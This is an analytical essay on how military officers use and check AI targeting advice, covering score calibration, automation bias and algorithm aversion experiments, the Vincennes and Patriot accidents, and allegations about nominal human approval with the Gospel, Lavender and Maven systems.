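A score for each detection gives more information than a yes-or-no flag only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often such detections are right. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a miscalibrated weather model. When it forecasts a 90% chance of rain, it rains only 70% of the time.

Engineers can correct the scores using cases with known answers that they kept out of the model's training. In the simplest method, they group these cases by score and count how many in each group the model got right. If 140 of 200 detections scored near 0.9 were launchers, the software will display 0.7 for such detections. Nizri and colleagues used a more flexible version of this method on a model that forecasts rain from Australian weather data. The average gap between score and outcome fell from 8.9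 percentage points to 0.8, while the model's accuracy barely changed, from 79.5 to 79.7 percent.

The average gap between score and accuracy can also be small when the gap is large for the detections that matter most. Suppose 90 of 100 detections have accurate scores and the other ten each score 0.95, although just 55 percent of detections like those ten are correct. The average gap is only four points, but an officer with a threshold of 0.90 might strike all ten.

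A score that is accurate in one place may be badly wrong in another. Suppose engineers calibrated the orchard detection's score of 0.81 on test images in which half the vehicles were launchers. A probability of 0.81 is odds of about 4.3 to 1, and the test began at even odds, so the evidence in the picture multiplied the odds by 4.3. In a valley where one vehicle in 20 is a launcher, the odds begin at 1 to 19. The same picture raises them to 4.3 to 19, a probability of about 18%, but the screen still displays 0.81.

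Engineers can correct for this if they know how common launchers are in the valley, but that may be what the staff are trying to find out. The correction also assumes that launchers and trucks look much as they did in the test images. CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and that data about combat are scarce.

People can make the same mistake about a whole system. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, write that Boeing trusted new software on the 737 Max because the company's earlier flight-control systems had been reliable. Those systems used different software to do a different job. Two of the new aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

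### Whether displaying the score helps

Even accurate scores may not change what people do. Nizri and colleagues asked 150 people whether they would cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a rain forecast, and 175 people whether they would approve loans. Calibrated scores did not lead people to report more trust in the model or to follow it more closely in their decisions. Each person saw only 20 cases, which may be too few for anyone to notice that scores are several points too high.

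Decisions did follow the model more closely when the researchers adjusted the calibrated scores for the way people perceive probabilities. People tend to treat very high probabilities as lower than they are, so in the researchers' example a true 80% appears on the screen as 90%. This would be dangerous in a targeting tool, because an officer who applied a 90% threshold to the displayed number would strike at a true probability of 80%. If C is nine times B, she would lose B per strike on average.

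With enough practice, people can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI's answers were right, seeing only its confidence in each one. When the scores were too high, participants accepted 62 percent of the wrong answers in the first ten of 50 trials but 19 percent in the last ten. They learned how far to trust the AI in general and how much weight to give to differences between its scores. Learning was much harder when high scores meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44 percent of that group failed to learn the pattern.

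Participants found out immediately after each judgement whether they had been right. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when this feedback is late or missing, as it often is for a targeting staff.

Knowing a system's average accuracy doesn't seem to be enough for people to trust it the right amount. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. Participants were right only 49.8 percent of the time after seeing its answers, although copying every answer would have brought them close to 76 percent if the AI's record held. The more confident they had been beforehand, the less likely they were to adopt an answer that contradicted theirs. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found in another experiment that the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to its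 answer.

Showing people an AI's confidence can influence them without improving their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice but decided no better overall. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so a warning that a case was doubtful did not help them resolve it. Experts in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) felt less confident when a forecast included its uncertainty. That may have been the right reaction, but their confidence was unrelated to how well they performed. A commander therefore can't assume that the most confident member of staff has interpreted the system's confidence score correctly.

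A warning is more useful to someone who has information that the software lacks. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a submarine display that alerts the officer when the software can't tell whether a vessel is military or civilian, and shows the software's confidence in each label. An officer who knows the local fishing boats might be able to tell which it is, but one who sees only the same blurred image probably can't, and would do better to treat the warning as a reason to hold fire.

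### What the formulas leave out

The threshold rule requires a probability that a headquarters rarely has. If a system is wrong 10 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 5 percent chance of getting 29 cases right in a row. So even a perfect run of 29 only just supports a claim of 90 percent accuracy. A claim of 97 percent would need 99 cases without an error, and one of 99 percent would need 299. Someone would also have to find out what happened in every case, and the conditions would have to resemble those of the current operation. Outsiders can't do these calculations for mine-hunting software in service, because navies don't publish its error rates.

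If the staff can only place p between 85% and 97%, a threshold of 90% doesn't tell them whether to strike, but they can still see that a check would be valuable.

The harm of a wrong strike relative to the value of a right one is even more open to dispute. Two commanders may agree that a strike is 90% likely to be right but disagree about whether to make it, because one considers a wrong strike four times as bad as a right one is good and the other considers it 99 times as bad. Working backwards from a commander's threshold can at least make this judgement visible, since anyone willing to strike at 80% is treating a wrong strike as at most four times as bad as a right one is good. CSET recommends that commanders set criteria for using these systems according to risk, and prepare their forces to change the software's settings as their tolerance for risk changes. But a headquarters under pressure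 could lower its threshold by declaring the target more valuable.

If B were nine times C, the rule would permit a strike with only a 10% chance of being right. Few people would accept a 90% chance of killing a family, however valuable the target, and the laws of war prohibit some such strikes altogether. The formula subtracts losses from gains as if the same people experienced both, but in the orchard example the brigade benefits from a correct strike, while a mistaken one may kill the family in the farmhouse.

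An officer who follows the rule also judges each strike separately. At 340 strikes a day, roughly the American rate in the war with Iran, a force acting on advice that was exactly 90% likely to be right would make about 34 wrong strikes daily. This is an illustration, not an estimate of Maven's errors. A commander who accepts a 10% risk once might not accept 34 wrong strikes every day. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, report the ICRC's more basic objection that killing should involve human intent and not be reduced to an algorithmic process. That objection would apply even to an officer who struck whenever a score passed 0.90, because the officer would be carrying out an algorithmic process.

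## Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Most people make some mistakes because they trust automated advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow such advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is likely to be right. An officer who applied a 90% threshold to well-calibrated scores would avoid both problems but would still make some mistakes.

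Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, such as by firing at a farm truck because the classifier labelled it a launcher. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, such as by overlooking a real launcher because the software drew no box around it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both kinds of error in a simulated flight task in 1999. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect aid monitored their instruments less well than those without one. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

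### How curing one error can worsen the other

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. An officer follows 72 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. Her headquarters could lecture her on the dangers of automation, which would make her more suspicious of every recommendation, or give her a second sensor, which would help her tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

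| Invented example | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 72 | 14 |
| After the lecture | 48 | 8 |
| With the second sensor | 76 | 5 |

After the lecture she follows fewer wrong recommendations, but she rejects 32 right ones instead of 8. This is an improvement if a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a right one is good, because her total loss then falls from 54 to 24 times the benefit of a right strike. If the two matter equally, she does worse after the lecture. The second sensor improves her results in both cases because it makes her better at telling right advice from wrong.

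*What is Human in Judgment?* argues that someone with a strong automation bias must have little algorithm aversion. That may be true of a person's general attitude to a system, but the same person can still both follow wrong advice and reject right advice. An officer who tossed a coin over each of 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, would on average reject 40 right ones and follow 10 wrong ones. Researchers therefore have to count the two errors separately.

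### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, using a guide to its features. The countries were the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds with only seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

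In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. The remaining rounds had no advice.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. How often they did so depended partly on their background in AI, measured by a score that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate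 how well they understand it.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. A person who never changed an answer would look free of automation bias but might be rejecting a lot of good advice. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people may also be less reliable than the others, because only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

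Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI were better at using an algorithm's advice. When people in this group changed an answer, the new answer was right about 50 percent of the time for those with the least background and nearly 70 percent of the time for those with the most.

The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to accept help from an adviser with "extensive testing and training", although the adviser in this experiment was no more accurate than chance. An officer who knows her own aircraft well would have much less reason to accept such help.

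### West Point cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn later worked with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point to give 236 cadets the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The researchers measured errors only in the five easier rounds, in which enough of the aircraft was visible for people to check the advice, and only when the advice came from an algorithm.

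Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. The two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of trials. A regression that adjusts for differences between the groups, such as age, sex and background in AI, estimates the rates of following wrong advice at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, about twice the unadjusted rates.

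The two sets of figures almost certainly have different denominators. Each participant did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an algorithm, so the civilians should have had about 1,560 easier trials with an algorithm and the cadets about 524. The study's totals, 1,592 and 516, are close to these estimates, so they seem to include trials with right advice, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. The regression includes only trials with wrong advice, which should be about half of each total.

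| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with an algorithm's advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on its advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice, if those were half | 18.0% | 7.8% |
| Regression estimate | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The higher percentages better indicate how often people follow wrong advice. Even these probably understate its influence, because some participants had already given the same wrong answer and had nothing to change. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but the cadets' rate is uncertain because it comes from only 20 errors. The regression's 95% confidence interval for that rate is 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

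The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem. If half the trials contained right advice, the cadets' 229 rejections in about 258 such trials would be a rate of 89 percent, and the civilians' rate would be 90 percent. People who could see the aircraft's features seem unlikely to have rejected correct advice that often. The count probably includes people whose first answer was right and who kept it after the algorithm agreed with them.

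The true rejection rates depend on how often the first answers were right. During practice, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent. If each group did as well in the easier rounds, then when right advice contradicted their first answers, cadets rejected it about half the time and civilians about 80 percent. But if both groups' first answers were right 65 percent of the time, the rates would be 68 and 72 percent. So the nearly equal figures of 44 and 45 percent don't show that cadets and civilians were equally averse to the algorithm, or that aversion was more common than automation bias.

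Information about testing also seemed to influence the cadets more than the civilians. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but about equally often whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst. The civilians showed no clear difference in either case. The study's tables and text give different overall rates of changing answers (14 and 6.5 percent for the cadets), so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

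### What the comparison can't settle

*What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that military education and training in AI may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI. But in the regression, neither background in AI nor accuracy in practice predicted who followed wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained after adjusting for both. The cadets differed from the civilians in many other ways, including how West Point selected them and perhaps how seriously they took a task about enemy aircraft. They also all attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.

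The surveys were also three years apart, with civilians taking part in 2022 and cadets in May 2025. By then, many people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. The researchers reply that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. They are right about identifying aircraft, but deciding whether to believe an algorithm does depend on knowledge of technology. It would be safer to repeat the experiment with both groups in the same month.

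The cadets also had little at stake. They earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course total for completing the survey, regardless of their answers, and the median participant finished in 12 minutes. They will graduate from West Point as second lieutenants, who have neither the experience nor the responsibilities of an officer approving strikes for a brigade.

The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission. Participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, so none could miss something because an algorithm gave no advice. Errors of omission are the more important kind for the map of protected sites, which may show nothing on a building.

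### Random advice about whom to kill

People followed wrong advice far more often in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a simulated missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

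The robot's advice was random. It agreed with half of the participants' answers and disagreed with the other half, whether they were right or wrong.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before any advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
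| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the first experiment, people's initial answers were right about 72 percent of the time. The robot contradicted them at random, so it was wrong in about 72 percent of those disagreements, and people would have done better to ignore it. They resisted somewhat more when they had been right, and they were more reluctant to abandon a judgement that a target was civilian than one that it was an enemy.

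The robot's appearance hardly mattered. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same figure on a screen. In the second experiment, people changed their identification in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a humanoid that talked and gestured, and in 65.1 percent of those with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. Replacing a conversational assistant with a simple table of options would therefore probably remove little of the bias.

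Participants' uncertainty about their own answers had more effect. When the robot disagreed, those who kept their answers had been about 66 percent confident in them beforehand, and those who changed them had been about 49 percent confident. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but they never found out whether its answers were right, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless.

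The task also explains much of the difference from the West Point results. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare the advice with what they saw. Holbrook's participants could look at the image again for as long as they liked, but it no longer showed the symbol, so they could check the robot's answer only against their memory. An officer who receives an estimate of how many people are in a farmhouse, and has no other source, is in much the same position.

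Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and their participants were students and members of the public. Random advice is also an extreme case that a buyer's first tests should reveal. The experiments show that people can defer heavily to a bad adviser they cannot check, but not how often a headquarters' own officers would do so.

### Military personnel who prefer a human's advice

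*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a later study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, found the opposite tendency among Israeli military personnel. Its two experiments, with 2,015 participants, used a close replica of a decision support system for targeting. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

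*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and argues that legal and ethical scholars have too readily assumed that people will defer to these systems.

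The replica and the participants make this study more relevant to targeting than a test with students or cadets. But a preference for human advice isn't necessarily algorithm aversion as defined here, which depends on whether the system was likely to be right. If the intelligence officers were more reliable than the system, participants should have been more willing to follow them.

Officers who prefer human advice can still show automation bias. Suppose only 40 of 100 proposed strikes are justified, and an officer approves 70 when a human analyst proposes them and 60 when software does. She prefers the human, but she still approves at least 20 unjustified strikes on the software's advice. Researchers have to know which of a system's recommendations are wrong to find out whether officers follow it too often. Shereshevsky calls for caution about his findings because they come from a single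 study with clear limitations.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (*Robots in the moral loop*, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and those of civilians. The adviser first recommended sacrificing the civilians to minimise total deaths, and 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answer. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

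There was no right answer, so the study can't show automation bias, but it suggests that after months of working together, a robot can influence a cadet's moral judgement about as much as a person can. Many of the cadets may also have been responding to whatever advice came last. A tool that puts one attack option first may similarly influence officers who have not yet decided how much risk to civilians they would accept.

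### USS Vincennes

The stakes are higher in real accidents than in these experiments, but the causes are harder to separate. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* uses the case as an example of algorithm aversion. In its account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

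The US Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of this. The ship's recorded data correctly showed the aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian identification code. Yet crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and had transmitted a military code, which they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

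Aegis tracked the aircraft but did not determine its type, so there was no automatic identification as a civilian airliner for the crew to reject. They had to work out what it was from its code, height, speed and course. The investigators thought the military code had probably come from another aircraft at the airfield the airliner had just left, because an operator's equipment was still set to receive signals from there. If so, the crew trusted a genuine signal but attributed it to the wrong aircraft.

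The investigators also said that men who expected an attack may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and only about seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and its destruction. One officer warned that the approaching plane might be a commercial aircraft. The captain relied largely on what his crew told him, and the large display in front of him did not show the aircraft's altitude.

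The crew misread and misreported the data, and the captain acted on what they told him. None of this suggests algorithm aversion, which would require the crew to have distrusted the data because they came from a machine. Teaching them to trust Aegis more might not have helped, since they believed its data showed a descending fighter. They needed an altitude trend that everyone could see, and someone with time to check which aircraft had sent the code.

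### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. They hit a British Tornado in March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing the pilot. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. They add that established practice favoured the automated settings.

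The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry gives good evidence that the battery's crew deferred to the system in the Tornado case. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats instead of spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

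The inquiry also found causes unrelated to the crew's attitude to automation. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so its crew lacked the wider picture other units could have given them. A more sceptical crew might have held fire, but this crew believed a missile was coming towards them and had little other information.

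The F/A-18 case is a weaker example of human deference. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts that the commander ordered the launchers to be ready while the Patriot was in a mode that would fire automatically, and it fired once they were ready. The people involved had accepted a false missile track, but they had not approved a shot as an officer approves an attack option, so the Patriot was acting as an autonomous weapon at that moment.

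The war also made false alarms especially likely to outnumber real threats. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in a 2005 report that allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. Software that mistook one sortie in 4,500 for a missile would have produced about as many false missiles as real ones. The board said operators had learned to trust the software and that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks. It recommended giving operators more control, with changes to software, displays and training.

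The Tornado accident therefore supports automation bias as an explanation, but their own service had taught the crew that bias. That case alone might suggest that crews should distrust the machine, and the Vincennes alone that they should believe it, but either lesson would still leave them with a minute or two to act and no quick way to find out which aircraft or missile a reading belonged to.

### What training has been shown to do

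The West Point cadets weren't randomly assigned to training, so their results can't show what effect it has. The nine-country survey gives a reason to be careful with short courses. If a little knowledge makes people more willing to change their answers on an algorithm's advice, an afternoon's introduction to AI could make officers more likely to follow wrong advice. But the survey compared people with different levels of knowledge and didn't follow anyone as they learned.

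There is better evidence for exposing people to a system's failures during training. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated control system with the help of an automated aid. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. The researchers concluded that such training reduces the risk of complacency but can't remove it. Li and Steyvers's participants likewise learned to correct for an overconfident AI through practice with immediate feedback.

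The robot in Holbrook's experiments warned people that it was fallible, but they still deferred to it most of the time. In Knocton and colleagues' study, knowing how often to expect false alarms didn't help participants tell mines from other objects. Both findings support using practice rather than warnings.

Changes to the interface can also make people think before they accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest "cognitive forcing functions", such as requiring time to deliberate before the advice appears or showing it only on request. They cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. Participants tended to like the most effective designs least, which could matter if officers can switch them off.

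Asking people for their own opinion first is not enough, however. Participants in both of Holbrook's experiments had as much time as they wanted and had to commit to an answer before they heard the robot's, yet most of them still gave way when it disagreed. Deliberation helps when people have other information to weigh. If an officer has no second source, a compulsory pause may only give the launcher time to escape.

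Giving people more information about a recommendation, as in the Israeli study, can reduce aversion, but the information must also help them notice when the recommendation is wrong. Otherwise they may approve more strikes, whether the recommendations are right or wrong. A trial of any remedy should therefore include some recommendations that the trainers know to be right and some they know to be wrong, and record how often officers follow each kind.

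Training on failures becomes harder as systems improve. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from automation bias when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew that practises with 100 recommendations from a system that is right 97 percent of the time will see about three wrong ones, too few to learn much from. If trainers plant 30 errors, the crew gets better practice at finding them but may come to expect a much less accurate system than the one it will use. Telling the crew the true rate afterwards might not correct that impression, since people who knew that an AI was right about 76 percent of the time still rejected too many of its answers.

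## When human approval becomes a formality

Training can teach an officer to spot bad advice, but it won't help her much if she has only ten seconds for each target or isn't allowed to refuse. Nominal approval is human sign-off given without the time, information or freedom to refuse that a real check needs. In the log, it looks the same as approval given after an hour of careful work, with a name, a time and the word "approved".

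Nominal approval comes from the conditions a person works in, which somebody else has usually set. A commander may want a certain number of targets by morning, or a government may have ordered a fast campaign after cutting the staff who used to do the checking. Nominal approval is easily confused with automation bias, which is a tendency in the person, because both let wrong advice through. Captain Ruiz has no automation bias, since she thinks the weapon-matching tool is poor, but her approvals are still nominal because she forwards its top option unless she has time to write an objection.

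An officer who accepts the software's first suggestion even though she has two hours and a second sensor has the opposite problem from Ruiz. Practice with a system that sometimes fails would probably help that officer. Ruiz needs fewer options to review or an easier way to refuse them, and a course on the dangers of automation would address a problem she doesn't have.

Hurried approvals can also lead officers to trust the software too much. An officer who has signed 400 of them and never heard of a mistake may well come to believe that the software doesn't make any.

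### What a real check needs

A reviewer needs enough time to find a serious error, some information that did not come through the software that suggested the attack, the competence to understand that information, and the freedom to refuse. Having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another, so extra time doesn't help a reviewer who can only reread an out-of-date record.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five ballistic missiles. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* recounts how Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, refused to report a confirmed attack because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles or more. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov could check the warning because he knew enough about nuclear war to find five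 missiles odd, and that knowledge didn't come from the satellites. His refusal broke protocol. He later told the BBC that nobody would have objected if he had passed the alert on and that his superiors were lucky he was on shift, which suggests that the safeguard depended on which officer was on duty.

Freedom to refuse depends partly on the burden of refusing. Ruiz has to justify a rejection in writing but not an approval, which is backwards if a wrong strike is much worse than a missed one.

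### Seconds per target

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One person approving 1,000 targets in that time without a break would have had 86 seconds for each. Twenty people dividing the targets among themselves, also without a break, would have had 29 minutes for each.

| Targets in 24 hours | One approver, no breaks | Twenty approvers, no breaks | Twenty approvers, 12 hours each |
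|---|---|---|---|
| 340 (average over the 38-day campaign) | 4 minutes | 85 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 (claimed capacity of Maven) | 17 seconds | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |

These times cover only review done on the day of the strike, but much of the review probably happened earlier. Defense One (2026) describes how planners convert a database of targets into a war plan, which operations staff then use to write tasking orders for units. Many of the first day's targets may have been in that database for months or years, so somebody could have spent hours reviewing each one.

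Preparing targets in advance gives reviewers more time, but the information also gets older, so someone has to check each target again shortly before the strike. If each check took five minutes, 1,000 targets would need about 83 hours of work. Twenty people could finish in a little over four hours, which doesn't seem long for a force that chooses the day it attacks.

The quality of the review matters as much as its length. If a system's advice is wrong for 100 of 1,000 targets, reviewers who catch 80 percent of the errors leave 20 wrong strikes, and reviewers who catch 20 percent leave 80.

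An outsider would find it hard to tell the two reviews apart by their approval rates. If neither rejects any correct advice, the good one approves 92 of every 100 recommendations and the poor one approves 98. A headquarters would learn more from how long each file stayed open, whether the reviewer consulted anything beyond the software, and what happened to reviewers who refused a recommendation.

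Extra signatures help only if the signers look at different things. Three reviewers who each independently catch half of the errors would together miss only one in eight. If all three rely on the same out-of-date database, they could easily miss every error that comes from it.

### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegation that human approval has become a formality concerns two AI systems used by the Israeli military in Gaza. The Gospel, or Habsora, proposes targets such as buildings to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Lavender, according to press accounts, lists people it links to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

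Aviv Kohavi, who led Israel's military until 2023, said that the division using the Gospel went from producing about 50 targets a year to 100 a day in the war of May 2021. The military attacked half of them. This suggests that people were choosing among the targets, although it doesn't show whether they rejected the rest as mistakes or had other priorities. In early November 2023 the military said that the same division had identified more than 12,000 targets in Gaza. None of these figures shows how long anyone spent reviewing a target.

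An after-action report on the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America found that the Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't. The military had discarded the records of cases that analysts examined and decided against, so the system couldn't learn from those decisions.

Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender in testimony that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024 and shared with The Guardian. They said that Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 men, and that the military approved its wide use after finding a sample of the list about 90 percent accurate. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to +972, officers used those seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

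If the 90 percent accuracy rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. Confirming that the target is male would catch the error if the software had picked out a woman, but not if it had picked out a man who shared a militant's name or had bought a militant's old phone.

Automation bias doesn't explain all of this testimony. One officer defended the practice by saying that nobody in wartime has time to examine every junior suspect, so one accepts the machine's margin of error. He knew the software made mistakes and considered them acceptable, so he wasn't overestimating it. The officers also described pressure from above for more targets. +972 also reported that the rules allowed officers to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior suspect. An officer could have identified the target correctly and still approved such a strike, so better review would have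 prevented only some of the alleged harm.

The Israeli military denies much of this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that the supposed system is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

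The officers and the military flatly disagree about what Lavender was. They disagree less directly about review times, because a directive can require an independent examination that tired officers under pressure finish in 20 seconds. If Israel published records of when each analyst opened and closed a file, they would show how long the reviews took. Without them, one officer's account of his own work is fairly good evidence that some reviews took only 20 seconds, but testimony from six people can't show how common such short reviews were.

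### Maven in the war with Iran

Maven's use in the 2026 war is better documented than Lavender's in Gaza, but the working conditions of its reviewers are no better documented. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" but did not name them. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise the first day's targets, at more than twice the tempo of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

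"Generate" may overstate what the software did if many of those targets were already in a database. The difference affects what an approver has to check, which is whether a newly found launcher really is a launcher, or whether an old entry that the software moved to the top of a list is still accurate.

Retired American generals have defended using AI to choose targets. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces used to leave a lot of the information they collected "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. This is a good argument, because software that reads this information could give a reviewer the second source she would otherwise lack.

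David Deptula, the principal attack planner of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether AI supports the kill chain (another name for the targeting cycle) or controls it. But AI would count as support by that test even when human approval is nominal, because an officer who approves a target every 86 seconds is still formally in control.

### The school in Minab

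On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Arab News put the total at at least 168 and noted in September that the United States had not disclosed whether AI played any part.

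The fullest account so far comes from officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal investigation, who told Bloomberg that month that the mistake began long before the war. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Defense One reported that, according to the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry, a fence had separated the building from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. An intelligence analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The database continued to list the site as a Guards facility.

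The officials said that the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming air assault left less time to finalise the targets, and that the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A separate investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had begun shutting down its programme for reducing civilian harm, which the law required it to keep, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).

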